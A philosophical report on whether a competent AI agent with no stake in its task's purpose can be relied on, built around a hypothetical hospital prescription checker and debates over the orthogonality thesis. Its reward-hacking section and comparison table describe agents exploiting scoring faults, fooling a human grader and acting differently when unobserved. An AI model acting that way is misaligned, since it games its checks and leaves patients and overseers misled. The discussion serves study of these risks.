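# Competence Without Caring: Can a Capable Agent Be Reliable if It Has No Stake in the Purpose of Its Task?

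## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An agent can do a task well because it cares about what the task protects, or without caring, if it knows accurately what earns a good mark. People have long asked whether they should depend on shopkeepers, officials and firms that are competent but don't care. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train AI systems largely by scoring what the systems do.

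Suppose a hospital runs an agent that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. When the agent finds one, it warns a pharmacist, who confirms or dismisses the warning. The hospital scores the agent by how many of its warnings pharmacists confirm. The job's purpose is what the hospital set it up to achieve, which is to protect patients. The pharmacist is the grader, a term that covers any person, test or program that does the scoring. Confirmations are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a purpose that is hard to measure. The agent's reward structure is everything that determines how its conduct earns credit or penalty.

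Hospitals already use systems much like this one. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave two junior pharmacists at a Chinese teaching hospital an AI model's warnings on 213 prescriptions. The model raised 77 warnings, and the pharmacists accepted 66. Senior pharmacists, who reviewed the same prescriptions independently, judged 5 of the acceptances and 1 of the 11 dismissals to be mistakes. Confirmation therefore matched the senior pharmacists' judgment for 71 of the 77 warnings, which is respectable for a proxy. But the sample contained no clinically significant drug interactions, so the study doesn't show how well the model or the pharmacists would handle one. The score also depends on how many prescriptions are faulty, which has nothing to do with the agent. About 80% of the warnings in this sample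 were right, but Liu and colleagues estimate that the figure would drop to about 35% for the same model if only one prescription in twenty were faulty.

Counting accepted alerts looks like a much worse proxy in other hospitals. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020, as Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If those reasons were sincere, many of the overridden alerts were useful, but a count of acceptances would record them as failures.

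There are still decent reasons to count acceptances. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), a review of medical records, found only 7.3% of a hospital's medication alerts clinically appropriate. Clinicians who see so many false alarms get into the habit of overriding them, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes clinicians missing true warnings as a result. So a hospital that wants fewer useless warnings will naturally look at the acceptance rate, and *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) presents a rate of 56.55% as a sign of one checker's success.

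### Four agents that could do the job

The simplest candidate is a pattern-follower. It has learned which combinations of drugs, doses and diagnoses go with a warning, and it sends a warning when such a combination appears, without representing either the score or the patient.

A score-modeller models what pharmacists confirm. To model something is to represent it accurately enough to predict it, whether or not it moves the agent. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, built roughly this kind of component. They trained several models on 6,453 prescriptions from a Taiwanese hospital to predict whether a doctor would accept or reject an alert, and the best model got well over four-fifths of the responses right. One input was the doctor's identity, which helps predict the response but has no bearing on whether two drugs will harm a patient.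 Poly and colleagues proposed hiding or softening the alerts that a doctor would probably reject, and listing them all in a weekly email. They wanted to protect patients from the effects of alert fatigue, but they trained the models only to predict doctors' responses.

An indifferent expert models the purpose of its task as well as the score. It can predict which patient will bleed and could explain why the hospital checks, but none of this motivates it, and it acts for the sake of something else. Philosophers discuss a human version, the "amoralist", whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes as a seemingly rational person who makes moral judgments and remains utterly indifferent to them.

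A committed checker represents the same facts as the indifferent expert, but these facts also motivate it. It treats the fact that the patient would come to harm as a reason to send the warning.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes moral competence, the capacity to identify and weigh what matters morally, from moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and answer for one's conduct. This distinction roughly matches the difference between the indifferent expert and the committed checker. Under a stricter definition of "competence" that includes concern for others, the indifferent expert would have neither moral competence nor moral agency.

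### Where the four come apart

On an ordinary day, nobody could tell these four agents apart. When a doctor prescribes a blood thinner together with a drug that strengthens it, each agent sends a warning, the pharmacist confirms it, and the agent earns the point.

Kant's shopkeeper poses the same difficulty. As *Kant on Moral Worth* retells the case, she charges inexperienced customers a fair price because overcharging is bad for business when she has competitors. Once she has cornered the market, the same motive may lead her to cheat them. Her accounts from the competitive years would look the same as those of a shopkeeper who was honest on principle.

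We can tell the checkers apart only when raising the score and serving the purpose require different actions. For example, a patient's notes might mention failing kidneys, which make the usual dose of one drug dangerous, in a hospital that gives credit only for interaction warnings. A software fault on the night shift might register a confirmation whenever a pharmacist closes the window. Or, on a public holiday, warnings might go straight to the wards, where nobody records what happens to them.

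| | Unscored danger (the kidneys) | Fault in the scoring (the night shift) | No observer (the holiday) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-follower | Warns only if the case resembles its training | Carries on, but drifts if further training rewards the fault | Carries on |
| Score-modeller | Stays silent | Floods the night shift with warnings | Has no reason to check |
| Indifferent expert | Foresees the harm; warns only if something else moves it to | Foresees the cost to patients and may flood the shift anyway | Depends on what else moves it |
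| Committed checker | Warns | Reports the fault | Checks as before |

The pattern-follower is more reliable over the holiday than the score-modeller. It has no representation of an observer, so the observer's absence doesn't change its behaviour. For a narrow job in a steady environment, that may be all the reliability a hospital needs. The indifferent expert is the hardest to predict, because understanding the purpose doesn't determine what it will do. It could perform excellently for years if whatever motivates it happens to favour patients.

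The committed checker's row assumes that the checker is also good at its job. An agent could care about every patient's safety and still send pharmacists too many false alarms. It could also overstep its role. A task's moral frame is the people, harms and obligations that give the task its purpose and limit how anyone may carry it out. A checker that locked the drug cabinet to block a doctor's considered decision might protect that one patient while violating those limits.

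### Comprehension and concern

The phrase "competence without comprehension", which sounds close to this report's subject, comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In a 2013 talk, *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they?*, he called it his "bumper sticker" for an idea he found in both Darwin and Turing. Natural selection produces superb designs although no mind understands them in advance. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), also by Dennett, gives the matching example from computing. Before Turing, "computer" was a job title, and the people who held it, many of them women with degrees, knew what arithmetic was. Turing saw that the work did not require this knowledge, because a machine that responds only to the symbol in front of it and to its own internal state can do arithmetic perfectly.

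Dennett's example from nature is the cuckoo chick, which hatches in another bird's nest and pushes the host's eggs out so that it gets all the food. The chick doesn't need to know the reason for this behaviour. Dennett's *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2018), a summary of his book on the evolution of minds, calls such reasons "free-floating rationales", which no mind represents until a biologist works them out. There are also good reasons for the pattern-follower's warnings, but they are in the pharmacology and in the heads of its designers, not in the pattern-follower itself.

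Dennett did not think comprehension was all or nothing. He argued that as competence grows, it becomes less and less persuasive to insist that it involves no comprehension. That view fits present AI better than the slogan "competence without comprehension" does. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, but warns against inferring agency from competence.

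Concern is different from comprehension. The amoralist lacks concern despite full comprehension, unlike the cuckoo chick, which does not understand what it does to its hosts. Discussions of AI often conflate concern with comprehension. Iashvili (2024), in *Beyond Competence*, describes present systems as competent without comprehension and likens them to a pocket calculator. He proposes comprehension as a safeguard, arguing that a system that understood morality would doubt itself before it misbehaved. But he makes an exception for a system deliberately given psychopathic traits. The exception matters because such a system would understand morality and be no safer for it.

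*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) may help explain why people so easily assume that a capable agent is reliable. On its account, people want robust competence from a pilot or a doctor, meaning a stable and flexible ability to succeed across varied situations. Track records are a poor guide to this because they are limited and come mostly from routine conditions, so people look for signs of understanding, which are quicker to check. This seems a sound way to judge ability, but an agent's ability to succeed in unfamiliar cases does not determine what it will try to do in them. A poisoner, for example, may understand drug interactions very well and use that understanding to do harm.

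Philosophers disagree about whether an expert can be indifferent. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Humean theory of motivation, belief never motivates anyone without a desire. A person can judge that an antibiotic will cure an infection and have no desire to take it, so an expert can be indifferent. Anti-Humeans hold that a moral belief can motivate a person by itself or produce the desire that does, and some of them add that only a full grasp of the situation has this effect. On their view, a failure to be motivated is a failure of cognition, so the indifferent expert must have missed something about the patients. AI theorists' orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, is part of the same dispute.

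### Three senses of "stake"

An agent has a stake in a task if it has a reason of its own for the task's purpose to be achieved. People mean at least three things by this.

The committed checker has a motivational stake because it takes harm to patients into account when deciding what to do. A stake in this sense need not involve the agent's survival or feelings. For example, someone who plants an oak for their great-grandchildren has a motivational stake in the tree, even though they will never sit under it.

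An agent has a survival stake when its continued existence depends on how things turn out. Dennett (2019) built an argument on this kind of stake in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* He once asked his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. The difficulty was making the robot answerable for keeping the clauses, not getting it to understand them. He thought it too invulnerable to make a credible promise, because confinement would hardly trouble it and taking it apart would not kill it as long as its information survived somewhere. Whether or not his argument holds, a survival stake can be tied to the wrong thing. If the hospital deletes any checker whose confirmations fall below a threshold, the checker's existence depends on its confirmations rather than on the patients.

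To have a felt stake in a task is to experience caring about it, as a nurse might when lying awake over a mistake. Nautilus' *Why Conscious AI Is a Bad, Bad Idea* presents the view that consciousness is rooted in living organisms' drive to stay alive, though it acknowledges that other theories are much less restrictive. If consciousness does depend on that drive, an agent with no life to lose feels nothing about its work, but something else might still motivate it. People often act well on principle when they feel very little, and whether a machine could always do so is a separate question from whether it is conscious.

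### Two senses of "coherent"

An agent has choice consistency when its preferences do not contradict one another. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it does not also prefer C to A. Choice consistency does not depend on what the preferences are for. A score-modeller that ranks every action by the confirmations it expects could be perfectly consistent, and so could Kant's shopkeeper, whose rule is to do whatever is profitable.

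An agent is stable across situations if it goes on serving the purpose when circumstances, incentives or observation change. This is different from having consistent preferences. The shopkeeper's preferences stay the same after she corners the market, but those same preferences now lead her to cheat her customers. An agent can also be stable without being consistent. A committed checker might have preferences about speed and caution that are muddled enough to keep it going in circles over some trivial choices, and still send every warning that mattered.

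The second property also comes up in moral philosophers' arguments about praise. Many want to say both that a praiseworthy act is never right merely by accident and that its worth doesn't depend on what the person would have done in other circumstances. Isserow, in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that these claims are in tension, because getting it right non-accidentally presupposes getting it right in other circumstances. The tension matters less to a hospital, because it needs to know what the checker will do on the holiday rather than whether the checker deserves praise.

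### Rewards and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a situation, and a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal settings so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely in similar situations and those that led to low rewards become less likely. Designers can seldom write the task's purpose as a formula, so the reward usually comes from a proxy, such as a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict which results human judges prefer.

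This loop doesn't require the agent to represent the reward, let alone want it. The algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. If a hospital trained a checker on confirmations from ordinary days, the training could in principle produce any of the four agents, because all four score the same on those days.

Reward hacking is scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the classic case, from 2016, in which an agent learned to steer a boat in the computer game Coast Runners. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly. To make learning easier, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, a technique called reward shaping. The agent learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again.

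Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification of the task rather than the learning algorithm, which worked as such algorithms do. They add that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a careless specification becomes more harmful as algorithms improve. Using a human grader does not remove the problem. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked to the human evaluator like a successful grasp. A pharmacist who confirms a plausible but empty warning is in much the same position.

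The boat's behaviour was reward hacking, although nothing suggests that the agent had any idea of a race or a score. The term describes what an agent does and what results, regardless of the internal process behind it. Reward-seeking describes that internal process, in which the agent chooses its actions based on what it believes the grader rewards. The score-modeller does this on every prescription it reads, but it may go for years without reward hacking if the pharmacists are careful and the software works.

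## Arguments that competence needs no moral concern

The best-known argument that an agent can be expert without caring starts from David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason can establish what is true and which means lead to which ends, but cannot supply the ends themselves. He thought it would not go against reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Such a man would be monstrous, but he need not have made any mistake in his reasoning. Likewise, a prescription checker could work out from a patient's notes that the usual dose will cause bleeding, and nothing in that reasoning would make it want to prevent the bleeding.

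Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, expect an artificial agent to use its intelligence to achieve its goals, not to conclude that they are pointless. Designers who want an agent to have good goals will therefore have to supply them, because greater intelligence won't produce them.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this separation into a claim about all possible agents, which he named the orthogonality thesis. He argued that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal as a means to something else.

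Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This skill can serve almost any goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating digits of pi forever, so the thesis is hard to deny under this definition. But the definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily call intelligence, including good judgment about what is worth doing, and critics have focused on that omission.

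Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, but neither exception concerns morality.

He also argues that the thesis would hold even if Hume were wrong about motivation. If some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might still have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be extremely good at planning.

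### What consistency requires

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, place this idea of intelligence in the tradition of classical decision theory, which holds that a rational agent maximises expected utility. To find an option's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which agents fit this description. They considered preferences between gambles, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and their result is now usually stated with four conditions:

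- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both options carry the same chance of ending in C instead.

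If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The converse also holds, and it matters more here. If an agent ranks gambles by the expected value of numbers assigned to their outcomes, its preferences will meet all four conditions, no matter how the numbers were chosen.

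Suppose a checker's utility is the number of confirmations it gets in a night. If it checks prescriptions honestly, it will get 10. If it exploits the software fault on the night shift, it has an even chance of getting 40 and an even chance that a technician notices and it gets none. The expected values are 10 and 20, so it exploits the fault.

The agent's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard. It ranks gambles by their expected number of confirmations, so it can compare any two, and its rankings never form a circle. It regards 10 certain confirmations as equal to a one-in-four chance of 40, which satisfies continuity. If both plans carried the same 50% chance of a power cut that wiped out the night's confirmations, their expected values would fall to 5 and 10, and it would still prefer to exploit the fault.

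Suppose the checker can choose between two nights with 10 confirmations each, and on one of them a patient dies of an interaction the checker didn't mention. The checker is indifferent between the two nights, and this breaks none of the conditions. Agents that minimised or maximised the number of patients harmed would also meet them.

The conditions also apply only to an agent's preferences at one time. An agent that wants as many confirmations as possible on Monday and as few as possible on Tuesday can be consistent on each day. Choice consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep the same goal, let alone a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* makes the related point that what it would be coherent for people to do can differ from what they have reason to do.

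### Could an intelligent agent question its goal?

Bostrom's most famous example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. Müller and Cannon think that such arguments rely on two different meanings of "intelligence". An AI would need general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, to escape human control. But they argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal.

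Müller and Cannon observe that people can step outside a task. An adult playing chess against a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program that realises it can't win if someone switches it off. This program is already considering something outside the game. They ask why it would stop there and never consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go, since the line "seems to be arbitrary."

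Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider the question, but to answer it the program needs a standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is its current goal. A paperclip maker wondering whether to protect ecosystems instead will judge by which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will usually keep its goal. He allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker would rewrite its goal for the sake of paperclips. Häggström cites Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, for more cases in which bargaining gives an agent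 a reason to change its goal.

Häggström admits that this reply has a weakness. It assumes that an agent can have a fixed final goal of this kind, and that assumption is part of the theory he is defending.

Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives much the same reply as Häggström. The thesis allows that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could be excellent at ethics and even write the best ethics papers in the world. But understanding what morality requires doesn't entail wanting to do it, and an agent that wants only paperclips has no motive to change its goal because of what it understands about ethics.

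People do revise their goals. Dung suggests that their truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But a hunger striker still has the drive to eat yet acts for the sake of something else, which also looks like a final goal. Dung also suggests, more plausibly, that humans and AI systems may simply differ in how they acquire their goals.

According to both replies, an agent will usually protect the goal it has. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the usual reason for expecting this. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail to do what any of its goals requires, because by the time it fails to achieve the old goal, it no longer has that goal. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper answers with an example in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue over two days.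 If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and leave the wall unfinished. The critic says that when Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting something necessary to get one.

Another participant in the discussion traces the disagreement to which values the agent uses to judge future states. One kind of agent maximises E[Σ V₀(sₜ)], the expected total value of all future states sₜ as judged by V₀, its current values. It has a strong reason to protect those values. Another kind maximises E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)], where Vₜ is the values it has when each state arrives. If it could, this agent would give itself values that are very easy to satisfy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions do not determine which kind an agent will be.

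Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* partly supports Bostrom. Using decision theory, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality biases agents towards preserving their desires, even if those desires were picked at random. This bias does not guarantee that agents will preserve their desires, but it makes Southan and colleagues' conclusion look too strong as a forecast of what agents will tend to do.

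None of this gives the paperclip maker a reason to become moral. If Southan and colleagues are right, an agent could replace its goal with any other without being irrational. A committed checker might also stop caring about patients without violating instrumental rationality.

### Moral truth and the amoralist

Perhaps moral knowledge itself would change what an agent wants. Häggström formulates this possibility carefully, although he doubts that it is true. It has three parts:

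- Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
- Cognitivism, in Häggström's sense: any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what morality requires will act accordingly.

Together these would make every sufficiently intelligent agent moral, and the orthogonality thesis would fail. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He had examined moral realism as a problem for the thesis in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) and judged such criticisms far from conclusive. He adds that a moral superintelligence might not be good for people. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, it might turn all available matter, including human brains, into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

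Moral realism and internalism both have serious support. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% leaned towards internalism and 45% towards the opposing view, externalism. He notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so probably fewer philosophers hold both realism and internalism than one might expect from the separate figures.

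Many internalists also hold only a conditional version, in which a moral judgment motivates someone if they are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet the condition, so Dung grants his opponents the strongest version, that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it.

Dung's reply relies on the amoralist, the standard counterexample to internalism. Such a person might give excellent moral advice and even teach moral philosophy. Externalists say that the amoralist makes moral judgments without being motivated by them. Strong internalists can't accept that description, but Dung points out that they usually deny only that the person is judging sincerely, not that someone could talk and reason this way. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that the amoralist uses "ought" as if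 in inverted commas. On another account, the amoralist isn't fully competent with moral terms.

Strong internalism therefore restricts what counts as a sincere moral judgment, but not what a highly intelligent agent might do. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone for paperclips, the internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. "This is not comforting," Dung writes. Likewise, an internalist may insist that the indifferent expert in the hospital only predicts what people call harmful and has never judged that it ought to protect anyone, but describing the expert this way would not make patients any safer.

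Dung's reply succeeds against internalism as a claim about concepts. It works less well against anti-Humeans who think the indifferent expert is unmotivated because it has missed something, since relabelling the expert's judgments doesn't show that it is free of this cognitive failure.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* allows that understanding moral facts may not be part of instrumental intelligence, so an agent might lack a faculty needed to comprehend them and still be superb at achieving its goals. *The domain of orthogonality*, an online essay, disagrees, arguing that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. The dispute depends on whether an agent that missed these truths would also be worse at prediction and planning.

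### What learning might produce by default

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, hypothesizes that the full development of general intelligence and the full development of ethical sensitivity have a common root, so that removing one would seriously damage the other. He doesn't claim that an intelligent but amoral agent is impossible. By ethical sensitivity he means a reliable capacity to notice ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. The agent need not feel anything, as long as it gives the goals of others weight for their own sake. In the terms used earlier, this is a motivational stake.

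He starts with how infants learn. An infant who refused to trust her own eyes and memory until she had proof of their reliability would never learn anything, because any proof would have to come through them. She also has to rely on other people before she can discover which of them are reliable. To predict what they will do, she must represent their goals and beliefs as different from her own, and she needs the same ability to recognise a harm or a need. Language, and the knowledge that people build up through it, survive only because enough speakers are sincere and helpful for listening to be worthwhile.

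Some of Railton's evidence concerns moral judgment. For years he has polled his students on cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers. Between 60% and 70% say you should not save the five by beckoning another man onto the track to stop the trolley. But 70% to 90% say you should wave the five to safety, even though someone else will see the gesture and step into the trolley's path. Most students also say they would have less trust in a roommate who had beckoned, but not in one who had waved. Railton infers that people judge an act partly by modelling the kind of person who would do it, though he treats these informal polls as only suggestive. Even if he is right, an indifferent expert could model people in the same way, just as it predicts which warnings pharmacists will confirm.

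His evidence about children's behaviour is more relevant to motivation. In their second year, children try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without encouragement or promise of reward. Three- and four-year-olds resist rules from people in authority if they think the rules are harmful or unfair. He also cites research linking psychopathy to poor planning.

Railton deals with clever manipulators by distinguishing between exploiting a community that shares knowledge and sustaining one. Manipulative people can do well for years by taking advantage of others' trust, but a whole community of them would learn much less. This is plausible for a community, but a single AI system can draw on knowledge that honest people have already gathered. The hospital's checker, for example, can use existing pharmacology without having to develop it.

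Dung recognizes that Railton's claim is about what is likely. He concedes that the claim is compatible with the letter of the orthogonality thesis, but says it conflicts with the spirit. His main reply is that an agent with a bad goal has no motive to revise it, and his own summary of the paper predicts that a system will usually keep bad goals "once it has them". But Railton is asking which goals a system would acquire as it becomes intelligent, and an argument about how agents protect existing goals can't settle that.

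According to Dung, developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to excel at almost any reward function (the rule that assigns its rewards), as long as the rewards aren't too rare. He points to game-playing systems that collect points by going round in circles, like the boat in Coast Runners. He argues that such a system's goals, if it has any, seem to follow the reward function however capable the system becomes.

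This is good evidence that narrow skill doesn't bring concern with it. It doesn't show the same for general intelligence, since a boat in a computer game never has to understand anyone. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to solve many complex real-world problems. If only some rewards could, general ability would constrain goals. He also treats a goal as only a pattern in behaviour, which couldn't distinguish the four checkers on an ordinary day.

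Railton's case also has a gap. His infants start with curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate, which he calls priors, and they grow up among people who respond in kind. He recommends giving machines similar priors and a similar upbringing. So even if he is right about children, it doesn't follow that a system trained in some other way would come to care about anyone. An AI model that learns to predict human writing learns a great deal about cooperation, but its training text includes writing by swindlers as well as by nurses.

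*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) presents a broader version of the objection. It argues that evolved intelligence is never neutral, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and concludes that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence develops without any values, but the values need not be moral ones. Cuckoo chicks, for example, evolved to push their host's eggs out of the nest.

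### From possible to likely

Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often defend this modest claim and then proceed as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who cites the thesis to show that a capable but uncaring agent would be dependable.

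Häggström illustrates the open possibilities by treating every possible goal as a point in a space and an agent's changing goal as a path through it. If the orthogonality thesis holds in a strong form, the path could end almost anywhere. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, every path ends at the one goal that morality prescribes. There could also be a limited number of end points, in which case the starting point would matter a great deal, or none, in which case the agent's goal would never settle. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, another online essay, grants that almost any goal is logically possible but argues that competition among agents would favour goals that promote intelligence itself, rather than human morality or making paperclips. This conjecture concerns which agents survive over the long run, and a hospital training one checker would need something more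 specific.

A checker that values only confirmations is possible, and its preferences can be consistent. But this doesn't show that training on confirmations would produce such a checker instead of a pattern-follower or a committed checker. It also doesn't show that the checker would keep those preferences as its training and circumstances changed, or that it would go on protecting patients even if it kept them.

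## Arguments that an agent must care about its task

Philosophers have two main arguments that an agent with no stake in its task would fall short. Some hold that it could not really understand the task. Others accept that it might understand the task perfectly well, but expect it to do the job only while it benefits from doing so. A hospital has more reason to worry about the second problem. The first argument would imply, more oddly, that no agent can be an expert at a task without caring about it.

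### Haugeland on giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in his 1979 essay *Understanding Natural Language* that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He was writing about reading, and one of his examples, retold in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, is about a friend whose pet rat used to follow her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled the rat out, and passers-by applauded.

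A German translator has to decide whether "sheepishly", in a passage about an embarrassed woman, means simply, stupidly or bashfully. Haugeland thought that only someone who appreciated the woman's embarrassment could choose correctly, and that appreciating embarrassment requires a sense of oneself that matters to one and that events can compromise. His argument therefore needs something close to a felt stake, but in oneself rather than in the translation.

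This argument has failed as a forecast of what machines could do with text. Haugeland accepted an outward test of understanding, which was whether a machine could use a text to answer the questions that competent people could answer from it. Language models now do this routinely. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, defends Haugeland but grants that current models meet the three easier requirements in the 1979 essay: conforming to a system of rules, using common sense, and keeping track of a whole situation. Haugeland's test sentence was about a raincoat left in a bathtub "because it was still wet", and ChatGPT correctly explained that the raincoat was wet, not the tub. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, also say that language models appear to have some understanding of language.

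Lemelin keeps the fourth requirement, that a reader must care about who it is. He treats this as the condition for reading at all, so a system that doesn't care who it is does not read, however good its answers are. That protects Haugeland's claim from counterexamples, but it also means a publisher has no practical reason to prefer a system that counts as a reader over one that doesn't, if both translate every story equally well.

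Haugeland's later argument, in *Having Thought* (1998), is harder to dismiss. He asked how a thinker can be wrong about something, and started from chess. A piece is a rook only because of the rules for rooks, so people who let it move diagonally when it's convenient aren't playing with a rook. He distinguished mundane skills, such as recognising and moving the pieces, from constitutive skills, which players use to tell whether what happens meets the game's standards.

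*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* gives an example outside chess. Someone sees a deer in a distant field, walks closer and sees a cow. The two sightings conflict only for a person who insists that deer don't turn into cows. Anyone who dropped that standard as soon as a sighting violated it would never discover a mistake. Haugeland's premises are that a thought is about the world only if it can be wrong, that it can be wrong only if the thinker holds it to a standard, and that holding it to a standard means refusing to tolerate violations. That refusal is a motivational stake in getting things right, and a thinker can have it without being mortal or having feelings.

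Haugeland applied this to science in Pagondiotis's interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). He said that someone who didn't give a damn about conflicts between theory and observation "couldn't possibly be a scientist". He called caring about such conflicts ordinary responsibility. A deeper kind is needed when the conflicts persist despite every effort to resolve them, and the scientist has to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory.

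Similar conflicts arise in the hospital. A laboratory might report that a patient who is sitting up and chatting has a potassium level that would normally stop the heart. A checker that insists on its standards will suspect a spoiled blood sample, while one that merely processes results may recommend treating a condition the patient doesn't have.

But an agent can insist on a standard without caring about it. A program that checks mathematical proofs rejects every invalid step it finds. Haugeland answered that people can refuse the rules they are given, whereas a computer cannot refuse whichever program has the highest priority. He thought it "absurd, and even vile" to describe a person's conscience as just another high-priority rule. This is more a conviction than an argument, and he said only that he was "quite confident" that machines lack the capacity.

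*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* finds a different weakness in Haugeland's account, on which standards can turn out to be unworkable but never mistaken. If everything people called a cat had always been a robot, Haugeland would have to conclude that there were no cats, while most people would say they had been wrong about cats. If their description is better, revising a standard is a way of learning from evidence, and a machine that learns well from evidence might do it too.

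Even if Haugeland is right, he has shown only that a thinker needs a stake in accuracy, which doesn't require a stake in the purpose of the task. A chemist can care intensely about synthesizing a poison correctly without caring who will swallow it. The score-modeller also needs a stake in accuracy, because it has to notice when its predictions about the pharmacists are wrong.

### Smith on reckoning and judgment

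The late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith adopted Haugeland's phrase but required more than Haugeland did. Smith divided intelligence into reckoning, the calculative rationality at which computers excel, and judgment, defined as dispassionate deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Mitchell's memorial essay, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes at length from the 2019 book in which Smith developed the distinction.

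Smith argued that the world doesn't come already sorted into objects. A thinker has to make sense of it as objects, which he called registering it, and can do so rightly or wrongly. In his view, the thinker must be able to tell the difference, and the difference must also matter to the thinker. AI systems represent the world in ways that matter to their users, but of the systems themselves he wrote, "Nothing matters to them." So Smith, too, required a motivational stake, but one that covers both the truth and the ethical situation in which the thinker acts.

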